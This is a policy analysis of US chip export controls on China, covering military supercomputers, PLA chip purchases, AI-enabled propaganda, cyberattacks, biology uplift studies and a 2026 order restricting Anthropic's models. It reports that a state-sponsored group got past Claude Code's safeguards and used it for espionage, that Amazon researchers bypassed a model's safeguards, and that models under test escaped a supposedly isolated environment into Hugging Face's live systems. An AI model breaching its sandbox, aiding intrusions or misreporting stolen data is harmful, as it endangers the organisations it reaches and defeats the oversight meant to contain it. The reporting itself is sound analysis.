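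Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues about NUDT's listing on the day it took effect. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use NUDT's alias in English and write its real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In October 2020 Cadence let NUDT, under its alias, transfer its contracts to Phytium, and Cadence kept supplying Phytium with software and designs until February 2021.

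These admissions are the best public evidence that American technology reached the builders of Chinese military supercomputers, which is the first step of the argument. They do not cover what the machines simulated. They also show that enforcement failed for more than five years. The law was already strict enough, since BIS had required a licence for everything sold to NUDT from February 2015.

### Which controls these cases support

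Phytium, a Chinese company, designed a general-purpose processor with American software, and a Taiwanese factory made it with American machines. The case involved no American AI chip. The controls that would have interrupted it are a licence requirement for the software, a rule that binds the factory, and the listing of Phytium and its military customers.

A limit on AI chip performance alone would not have stopped the makers of the two Chinese supercomputers from buying these processors. The 2022 limit was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Phytium's 64-core server processor performs a little over half a trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of between 30 and 40. Intel's Xeon Phi, the accelerator in the original Tianhe-2, performs about one trillion, which gives it a TPP of about 64.

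The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have understood this, because the 2022 rule has other provisions that fit the Phytium case much better. A Chinese company that develops an advanced chip with American software needs a licence to send the design abroad for manufacture. BIS justified this by citing the "historical precedent" of Chinese-designed chips being diverted to military modernisation. The supercomputer rule also covers slow chips, and it applies to foreign-made items too, as Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, explained to its staff.

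Chinese scientists told *The Washington Post* that commercial American engineering software also saved them time and money on wind tunnel tests and launches, according to an article in the Press Herald. Some weapons need very little computing power on board. Chinese engineers put an Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars into the control system of a hypersonic engine, the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported. The module is about one-fiftieth as fast as an H100 and needs no licence.

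The supercomputer argument does apply to AI chips in one respect, because an H100, though built for AI, is far faster at 64-bit arithmetic than anything in the original Tianhe-2, and weapons laboratories have bought such chips. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory, has been on a US blacklist since 1997. It still obtained chips made by Intel, Nvidia and others at least a dozen times after 2020, through Chinese resellers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans*. The journalists also found 34 of the laboratory's research papers that mentioned American chips, and nuclear experts linked at least seven of these papers to maintaining the nuclear stockpile. This evidence is stronger than that in the Phytium papers, because the scientists'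 own publications connect the chips to nuclear weapons work.

China no longer needs American chips to build a very fast computer. An unnamed insider quoted in *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* said that two Chinese exascale machines with Chinese processors had passed the standard speed test in March 2021, a month before BIS listed Phytium. The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* reported that LineShine, which uses no American chips, took first place in the TOP500 in 2026. It has 20,480 processors and stands in the Shenzhen centre that BIS listed in 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer*. Its owners have not disclosed who made the processors, so outsiders cannot tell how much the chips depend on foreign factories or tools. Controls on finished chips can still make such machines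 more expensive and slower to build, but they can hardly prevent them.

### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

Chinese army units publish many of their tenders and contracts. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, written before the October 2022 rule, examined 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips in total. American companies had designed nearly all the chips. Probably none of them needed an export licence at the time, and none of the seven suppliers was on an American blacklist. CSET found no public orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

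In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), John Costello, a former White House cyber official who works for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 procurement records and identified 374 companies in the trade. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, the Chinese military asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of the requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800.

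The New York Times reported in *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) that the buyers came from almost every branch of the armed forces and included units that simulate nuclear explosions. The largest buyer was the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance. In January 2024, one of its units in Beijing asked for four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program.

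The records show what units asked for and what suppliers agreed to provide, but not what arrived, so Costello went too far in telling The New York Times that they showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. They are better evidence that the controls disrupted the military's purchasing. After 2022 the Jiangnan institute had to readvertise some tenders because nobody had fulfilled them, and Costello estimated that the military took about a year to find ways around the rules.

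*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, describes similar requests from more recent years. In May 2025 a military laboratory wanted sixteen H100s to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. In July 2025 another unit asked for a server with H20s for a simulation system. In 2024 a third wanted to rent 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to have Nvidia's A100 or its older V100. McFaul and Bresnick counted hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026 but could not estimate how many chips the military uses.

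Nvidia calls the idea that the army relies on a few dozen second-hand chips "silly" and says that China has more than enough of its own. Its spokesman pointed out that advanced AI systems run on 100,000 chips or more. This is a fair answer to the claim that the army depends on Nvidia, but the tenders include smaller jobs, such as cracking passwords or modeling a radar signal, that do not need 100,000 chips. Nvidia's response also does not explain why units kept asking for its products by name when Chinese ones were available.

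### Why a list of military users is not enough

Controls in the first Trump administration mostly targeted particular companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The usual objection to this approach is that civilian buyers can pass chips, or the results of using them, to the army. China's government has encouraged exchanges between the civilian and military sectors for decades. Deng Xiaoping urged defence companies to make civilian goods in 1978, Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. Officials now use the term less in public, but their aims have not changed much.

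*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who supplies China's military with AI, using 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024. It focuses on the 338 organisations, out of 1,560 winners, that won at least two contracts. Nearly three quarters of these 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. The vast majority of the companies and research institutions in the full dataset were under no US sanctions. The traditional defence sector still led, with eleven of the fifteen largest winners. Most contracts were small, and the 2,090 with a published value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000.

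The United States has been slow to add even well-known suppliers to its Entity List. Inspur, the customer for the Intel chips that the government blocked, was not added until 2023. In March 2025 BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries for helping to develop military supercomputers, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Nvidia partners have won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List, though not every deal involved Nvidia products.

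Universities are the hardest case because many do both civilian and military research. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, according to *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* (Tom's Hardware). C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes obtained at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It reported that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

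Some of those ties to the military are weak. For example, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) cites a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal remotely. The concern is that the university has supplied a design institute owned by a state shipbuilder. By that standard, most large technical universities in the world would count as military users. US officials may still be unable to tell which Chinese universities will share their chips with the army, and that is the real argument for restricting exports to the whole country.

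A country-wide rule removes the need to guess who the customer is, but it is less effective at stopping small purchases. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024, according to The Wire China. A laboratory that wants a few dozen can buy them from smugglers, but a company that wants 100,000 in one place will find it much harder. The rule therefore probably hinders commercial AI developers more than it hinders the army.

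McFaul and Bresnick found that the Chinese army uses the work of commercial AI developers. Units have asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its models on American-designed chips, to translate documents, control groups of drones, attack computer networks and produce propaganda. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of tenders from 2023 and 2024 for systems used in command, surveillance and targeting. If the army gets its AI from companies, slowing the companies should eventually slow the army. The size of the effect is uncertain, since a year-old model may be good enough for translation and many other routine tasks.

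This argument is about commercial AI in general rather than a particular supercomputer, and it is a better military reason for a broad ban on AI chips than Tianhe-2 or Phytium. In 2022, CSET's researchers did not think it justified cutting China off completely. They proposed controls that would be agreed on with allies and based on chips' technical features, and warned that an embargo would alienate partners and damage the American chip industry.

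### How many chips make a supercomputer

The limits for a supercomputer in the 2022 rule are 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32, within 41,600 cubic feet. Tianhe-2 would have crossed the first limit with its new Intel chips but was well below it without them. Dividing each limit by a chip's maximum speed, as Nvidia specifies it, gives the number of chips that a buyer needs:

| Chip | 64-bit speed (trillions of operations per second) | Chips for 100 petaflops at 64 bits | 32-bit speed (trillions of operations per second) | Chips for 200 petaflops at 32 bits |
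|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 1,493 | 67 | 2,986 |
| H800 | 1 | 100,000 | 67 | 2,986 |
| H20 | 1 | 100,000 | 44 | 4,546 |

H100s reach the 64-bit limit first. The two chips that Nvidia made for China reach the 32-bit limit first, by a wide margin, because Nvidia removed nearly all of their 64-bit speed.

The volume limit makes little difference to the lower figures. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, 4,546 H20s fill 143 racks. Each rack takes up about 50 cubic feet, so together they occupy some 7,200 cubic feet, which leaves plenty of room for aisles. But the 100,000 H20s needed for the 64-bit definition would fill 3,125 racks and about 156,000 cubic feet, nearly four times the limit. In practice, an H20 machine built from ordinary servers could not meet that definition.

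Nvidia told investors that the US government had informed it on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would be "used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer" in China. It dropped its objection to H20 sales three months later.

The reason is a sound reading of the rule. A cluster of 4,546 chips is an ordinary size for a large AI company, and Nvidia could not know how many chips its customers would connect. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reported an argument by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility "very likely in breach" of the limits, and that the machine on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model was probably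 in breach too.

The claim about DeepSeek is uncertain. The company said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which can perform about 137 petaflops of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, well under the threshold of 200. They would reach about 1,000 petaflops in TF32, Nvidia's faster substitute for 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps only 19 bits. The claim is right if BIS counts TF32, or if DeepSeek's machine had about 940 more chips than it used for V3.

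The reason is much weaker as an explanation of the danger from weapons. A machine with 4,546 H20s would legally be a supercomputer, but it would manage only about 4.5 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, roughly a seventh of what Tianhe-2 achieved in 2013. A weapons laboratory could get more 64-bit performance from 70 smuggled H100s.

The H20 can still be useful for some simulations. Many programs that simulate airflow spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, and the H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's. A program that does only two operations on each 64-bit number it fetches could run about as fast on either chip. Programmers can also build some 64-bit calculations from many low-precision ones. But these are special cases, and a laboratory with a choice would rarely pick the H20.

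The licence requirement was probably about AI, because the two features it covered, memory bandwidth and link speed, make the H20 good at running large models. The government may have described an AI chip as a supercomputer risk because the supercomputer rule was already in force and let BIS impose a licence by letter on a chip that was below every performance limit.

Later policy also suggests that nuclear and hypersonic simulations were not the US government's main worry. In January 2026 BIS began to consider exports of the H200, which has the same 64-bit speed as the H100, so 1,493 of them reach the supercomputer limit. Only about 612 of AMD's MI325X chips are needed to reach it. A government mainly worried about these simulations would have withheld both chips before it restricted the H20.

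## Propaganda, cyberattacks and bioweapons

The chip rules also cite harms that people could cause with AI models: disinformation, cyberattacks, and biological weapons in the hands of amateurs. Chips are less directly linked to these harms than to the work of a weapons laboratory, because a developer uses thousands of chips to train a model that someone else may then misuse on a few chips or over a network. A chip shortage can hinder training or limit the number of copies, but it hardly affects someone who needs only one copy of an existing model.

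### Propaganda

The worry about disinformation is that a government could use models to write convincing posts in any language, cheaply and in huge numbers. Chinese agencies and contractors have tried this, but the campaigns that OpenAI has exposed reached very few readers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. OpenAI concluded from the reports that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The staff also ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own machines.

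In October 2025 a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. When OpenAI's investigators looked for the posts, they found YouTube videos with single-digit views and posts on X that typically got no reaction. The most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. The investigators probably missed some posts, because by the user's count the platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts within days.

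OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more campaigns. One group, who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other group produced cartoons and comments attacking US tariffs and technology policy. Both used ChatGPT, although OpenAI does not allow access from China. Most of the posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI put the tariff campaign in the lowest of the six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence campaign spreads. OpenAI has a reason to exaggerate the threat, since it depends on data centres and accounts connected to the tariff campaign had spread false stories about it. Its finding that the posts got little response is therefore fairly credible.

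An operation that OpenAI exposed in February 2026, probably Russian, did better than the Chinese campaigns. Its operator got articles onto real African news sites under the name of an academic who seems not to exist, and OpenAI rated it at the low end of category four. It did well because it published in outlets that people already read. The Chinese campaigns had plenty of text but no audience, and more computing power would not have given them one.

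The law enforcement user also described campaigns to wear down individual dissidents. View counts don't measure this harm, because a target can suffer from messages that nobody else reads. Operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the activist Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported such rumours about him in 2023. They also claimed to have filed thousands of complaints against another critic, Hui Bo. When OpenAI checked, X had restricted Hui Bo's account, but OpenAI could not confirm why. Most of these tactics depend more on patient staff than on AI.

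A shortage of chips would not hinder such campaigns at either step, because the models already exist and writing comments takes very little computing. An operation with 5,000 fake accounts, each posting 20 comments of 50 words a day, would produce 5 million words a day, or roughly 80 tokens (word fragments) every second. An H20 can read the weights of a capable mid-sized model (30 gigabytes) from its memory about 130 times a second. Each read yields at least one token, so a single chip could write everything the operation posts.

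### The espionage campaign of 2025

Cyberattacks using AI have already done damage. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity in its programming tool, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the users belonged to a group that the company judged "with high confidence" to be sponsored by the Chinese state. They used the tool to try to break into about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

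Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It looked for weaknesses, collected passwords, extracted private data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each hacking campaign. At its busiest, the model made thousands of requests, often several a second.

The percentage describes the quantity of work, but people did some of the most important parts, choosing the targets and building the system that directed the model. They also could not fully trust the results, because Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as stolen secrets. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites independent analysts who found the tools unsophisticated and largely open source. The volume was new, and so was the way one system coordinated the whole attack. The paper adds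 that the AI campaigns seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated software.

Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, and outsiders can do little to check its estimate. It also sells Claude as a tool for defending networks, so it benefits commercially when customers worry about cyberattacks. Still, the company was admitting that spies had got past its safeguards, and a developer is unlikely to invent such a failure.

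Chip controls were irrelevant to the attack because the attackers needed no advanced chips of their own. They used Claude, which runs in data centres that serve Anthropic's customers. Anthropic stopped the attack over about ten days by banning the accounts as it identified them.

### Kimi K3 and the closed models

A company cannot block people from using a model they have downloaded. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and announced that it would publish the weights by the end of the month. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

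They used two tests. ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The second test is a simulated company network of about twenty computers. An attacker must complete 32 steps to get through it, which would take a human expert around 20 hours.

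| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws leading to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that got through the whole network, out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model until then. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the simulated network on average. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. A real attack would usually be harder than the simulation, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. With only one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent.

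The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. They did not have to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A real attacker would therefore be choosing between an open model that helps and a stronger closed model that usually refuses, so the practical gap between them may be smaller than the gap in their scores.

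The scores do show that a better model makes a large difference. The strongest closed models have also broken into a real company's systems by accident. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in July 2026, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

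A shortage of chips matters most for cyberattacks during training, because China's developers need computing power to build a model as strong as the best American ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Both measurements date from after the first chip rule, so the controls have not stopped the gap from narrowing. It might have narrowed faster without them, and these tests don't show how much of the lag comes from a lack of chips.

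Running a model as large as Kimi K3 is a smaller obstacle. At four bits each, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary servers with eight chips each would hold the model comfortably. Sixteen H200s are about a fiftieth of the number at which the November 2026 remote access rule applies.

The cost is also low. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the simulated network. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At GLM-5.2's price, an attacker whose model succeeded once in ten attempts would pay about $460 for each success. Breaking into ten thousand such networks would cost less than $5 million. Real networks would take more attempts, but a government could afford many times that amount.

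### Help for amateur biologists

Officials also feared that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The evidence comes from experiments rather than incidents, and their results are mixed.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants received training only in safety and how to use a model, and had to work out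 for themselves which materials to order.

Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent) finished the three core tasks. These numbers are too small to rule out that models more than doubled the chance of success, or that they cut it by three quarters. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.

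Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. Their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine work but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think less of them, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped.

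Models made a much bigger difference to tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on written and programming tests. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in a virus laboratory, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. Models gave no advantage on one test. The researchers suspect this was because they had given participants the key scientific paper, so participants had to interpret it but not find it.

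The two studies are compatible, because a novice with a model can give better answers and still fail in the laboratory, where contaminated cells and clumsy handling ruin the work. The laboratory trial is the better guide to the danger, but it tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. It also covered only making a virus, while a weapon would require the right virus, in quantity, and a way to spread it.

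Chip controls have almost no direct effect on this kind of misuse. Participants in the trial sent an average of 23 messages a day, which a small fraction of one server could handle. Amateurs could not train an advanced model even without the controls. A government that wants biological weapons can hire virologists, so help for novices adds little to what it can already do. More advanced AI might help its experts design something new, but neither study tested that.

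### Misuse that chip controls miss

These cases are a serious objection to the misuse argument for chip controls. The spies of 2025 and the people behind the two propaganda campaigns of June 2026 each used an American model through an American company's service, while the staff of the "cyber special operations" ran models that anyone can download. None of them needed a large number of restricted chips. UK AISI points out that developers permanently lose control of a model once they publish its weights, because users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. Chip rules can do nothing about the models already in circulation.

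Defenders of the controls can answer that the next models matter more than the present ones. If Chinese developers have fewer chips, their strongest models should arrive later. Companies and governments can use that time to find and fix software flaws with the help of the best closed models, before an unrestricted model of the same quality appears. UK AISI describes this lag as time to prepare. The strategy suits software because a company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it. A few extra months would help much less against a new pathogen, because vaccines and better hospital defences take far longer. The argument also assumes that American developers will not publish the weights of equally capable models, and that the safeguards on their closed models will mostly hold.

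A second answer is that export controls limit how many copies of a model a country can run. In its remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to restrict computing power that could be used for "training or running" advanced models. The number of copies matters a great deal for some kinds of hacking, such as searching millions of lines of code for unknown flaws or attacking thousands of organisations in the same week. But a government decides who gets its country's chips first. China's intelligence services would be among the last to run short, long after the companies that serve ordinary customers, just as its weapons laboratories can obtain a few dozen smuggled processors.

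The case for chip controls is stronger against states than against small groups, and stronger for cyberattacks than for propaganda or bioweapons. A state can afford to train advanced models, and it gains from having a stronger model than its targets are ready for. Its propaganda depends more on reaching readers than on having chips. Criminal gangs and terrorist cells use models that others have trained, and they can operate from countries where two servers need no special licence. Controls affect these groups only by delaying the developers whose model weights they will eventually download.

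Export controls may even increase the risk of misuse, because a developer that lacks the chips to serve many customers has a reason to publish its weights and let others supply the hardware. But China's government also has reasons to worry about what small groups might do with those weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some analysts think Beijing could restrict future releases if somebody used Chinese models against Chinese interests.

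### The order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government applied the misuse argument to AI models themselves. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defending computer systems. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic by letter to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either. The government had used the same kind of direct letter to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip a year earlier.

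The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on. Within hours, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was disabling both models for every customer worldwide.

Press accounts of Lutnick's reasons differ slightly, though Reuters and Bloomberg journalists both saw the letter. The Reuters article, Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), gives the reason as a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg's article, carried by News Times (2026), says Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use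 for intelligence. The two accounts are consistent if Lutnick named a danger that the law recognises but gave no evidence that it was real. Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the government had published neither the order nor the reason for it. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask for the factual basis of the finding about military intelligence, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

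The immediate cause seems to have been a report from Amazon. Its researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit the flaw. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, Amazon's findings reportedly made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration. If so, Chinese military intelligence could get from a Chinese company anything the order denied it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter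 supporting its position.

The risk of a broader failure of the safeguards was a better argument for the government than the one bypass. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and only safeguards kept users of the public version from those abilities. Lawfare rejects the policy of denial but grants that such a model could give a hostile actor "real advantages" if its guardrails failed. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a general method of defeating safeguards of this kind. An official could reasonably treat a small bypass as a warning of a larger one. That would justify asking for repairs, but it does not explain why the government had to cut off every foreign user at once, including allies.

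Anthropic and the government were already in dispute. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The dispute makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much the order was motivated by concerns about the models.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The exemption also covered the company's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) calls this outcome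 a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it said blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old one did.

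Unlike chip controls, an order like this would have reached the attackers of 2025, who depended on continued access to an American company's model. The order also took effect the same day. Its legal basis was uncertain, however. Export control specialists told Reuters that people generally use AI models over a network, and that the export rules do not cover such use. The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but BIS never enforced it, and weights are different from access to a running model.

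The order also took a defensive tool away from the people who needed it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning, some in the middle of their work. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The two expect such governments to look for substitutes, and suggest open-weight models, many of the strongest of which are Chinese, as one form of safeguard.

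They compare controlling open models with American attempts to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s. Those controls failed because researchers published the methods and programmers shared the software, and the government had largely abandoned them by 2000. The comparison fits Kimi K3 well, since anyone with a copy can make another, but it fits Fable 5 poorly because Anthropic never gave customers the weights and could withdraw the model from all of them in an evening.

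## From more chips to a lasting lead in AI

The AGI argument concerns who gets ahead in AI and whether anyone can then catch up. Its supporters believe that if the United States keeps advanced chips from China now, it may gain an advantage that lasts for decades. The argument has six premises:

1. Developers with more compute can build more capable AI.
2. A country that loses access to the best chips cannot soon replace them.
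3. Export controls can therefore keep China's AI behind America's.
4. Capable AI speeds up research on AI itself.
5. A small lead therefore lasts, or grows.
6. A lasting lead in AI decides military and economic power.

Researchers call the process in the fourth premise recursive self-improvement: each generation of AI helps to build a better one, possibly faster each time.

### Who makes the argument

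Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, have made nearly all of the argument that more chips lead to a lasting lead in AI. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), published in *The Wall Street Journal*, they wrote that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades, because "AI gains will likely compound on one another".

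Later that month, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that if China cannot get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have AI smarter than almost everyone, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If China can get the chips, he wrote, both sides will have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from rules that hold them back.

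The former officials accept less of the argument. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said he became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that computing power would decide the competition in AI. But he also said the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", and that the best defence of a compute lead is that it "buys us time". He now advises Anthropic and other companies.

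Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in the summer of 2025 that as national security adviser he had treated the arrival of transformative AI within a couple of years as "a distinct possibility". He wanted the United States to get there first and thought that denying China chips would help. But he had "a hard time" with abstractions such as recursive self-improvement. Both men therefore accept the first three premises, but neither bases the policy on a self-reinforcing lead.

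### Scaling laws and reasoning models

A scaling law is a measured relationship between the resources used to train a model and the model's performance. In 2020 Amodei and his colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that a language model's prediction error was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the compute used in training. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89.

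A small fall in error can bring a large gain in ability. Amodei gives a made-up example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent. If each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute is 20 points behind rather than a tenth as good, and it can reach the rival's current level later.

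Better training methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability. If a developer learns to train twice as efficiently, a model that would have cost $10 million costs $5 million. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that such improvements were cutting the cost of a given level of ability to about a quarter every year. A company with few chips can therefore usually match the previous year's best models. But developers generally spend the savings on training stronger models, so by then the leaders are ahead again.

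Reasoning models changed where developers spend their compute. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train an ordinary language model to do this by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many AI tests into one index, found that the top score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training.

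Both the attempts and the long answers require more inference, which makes chips with fast memory, such as the H20, more valuable. The new method also gave companies with few chips a temporary chance to compete. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending on this training was still so low that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million, which many companies could afford, brought huge gains. He expected that chance to disappear as budgets rose to hundreds of millions of dollars.

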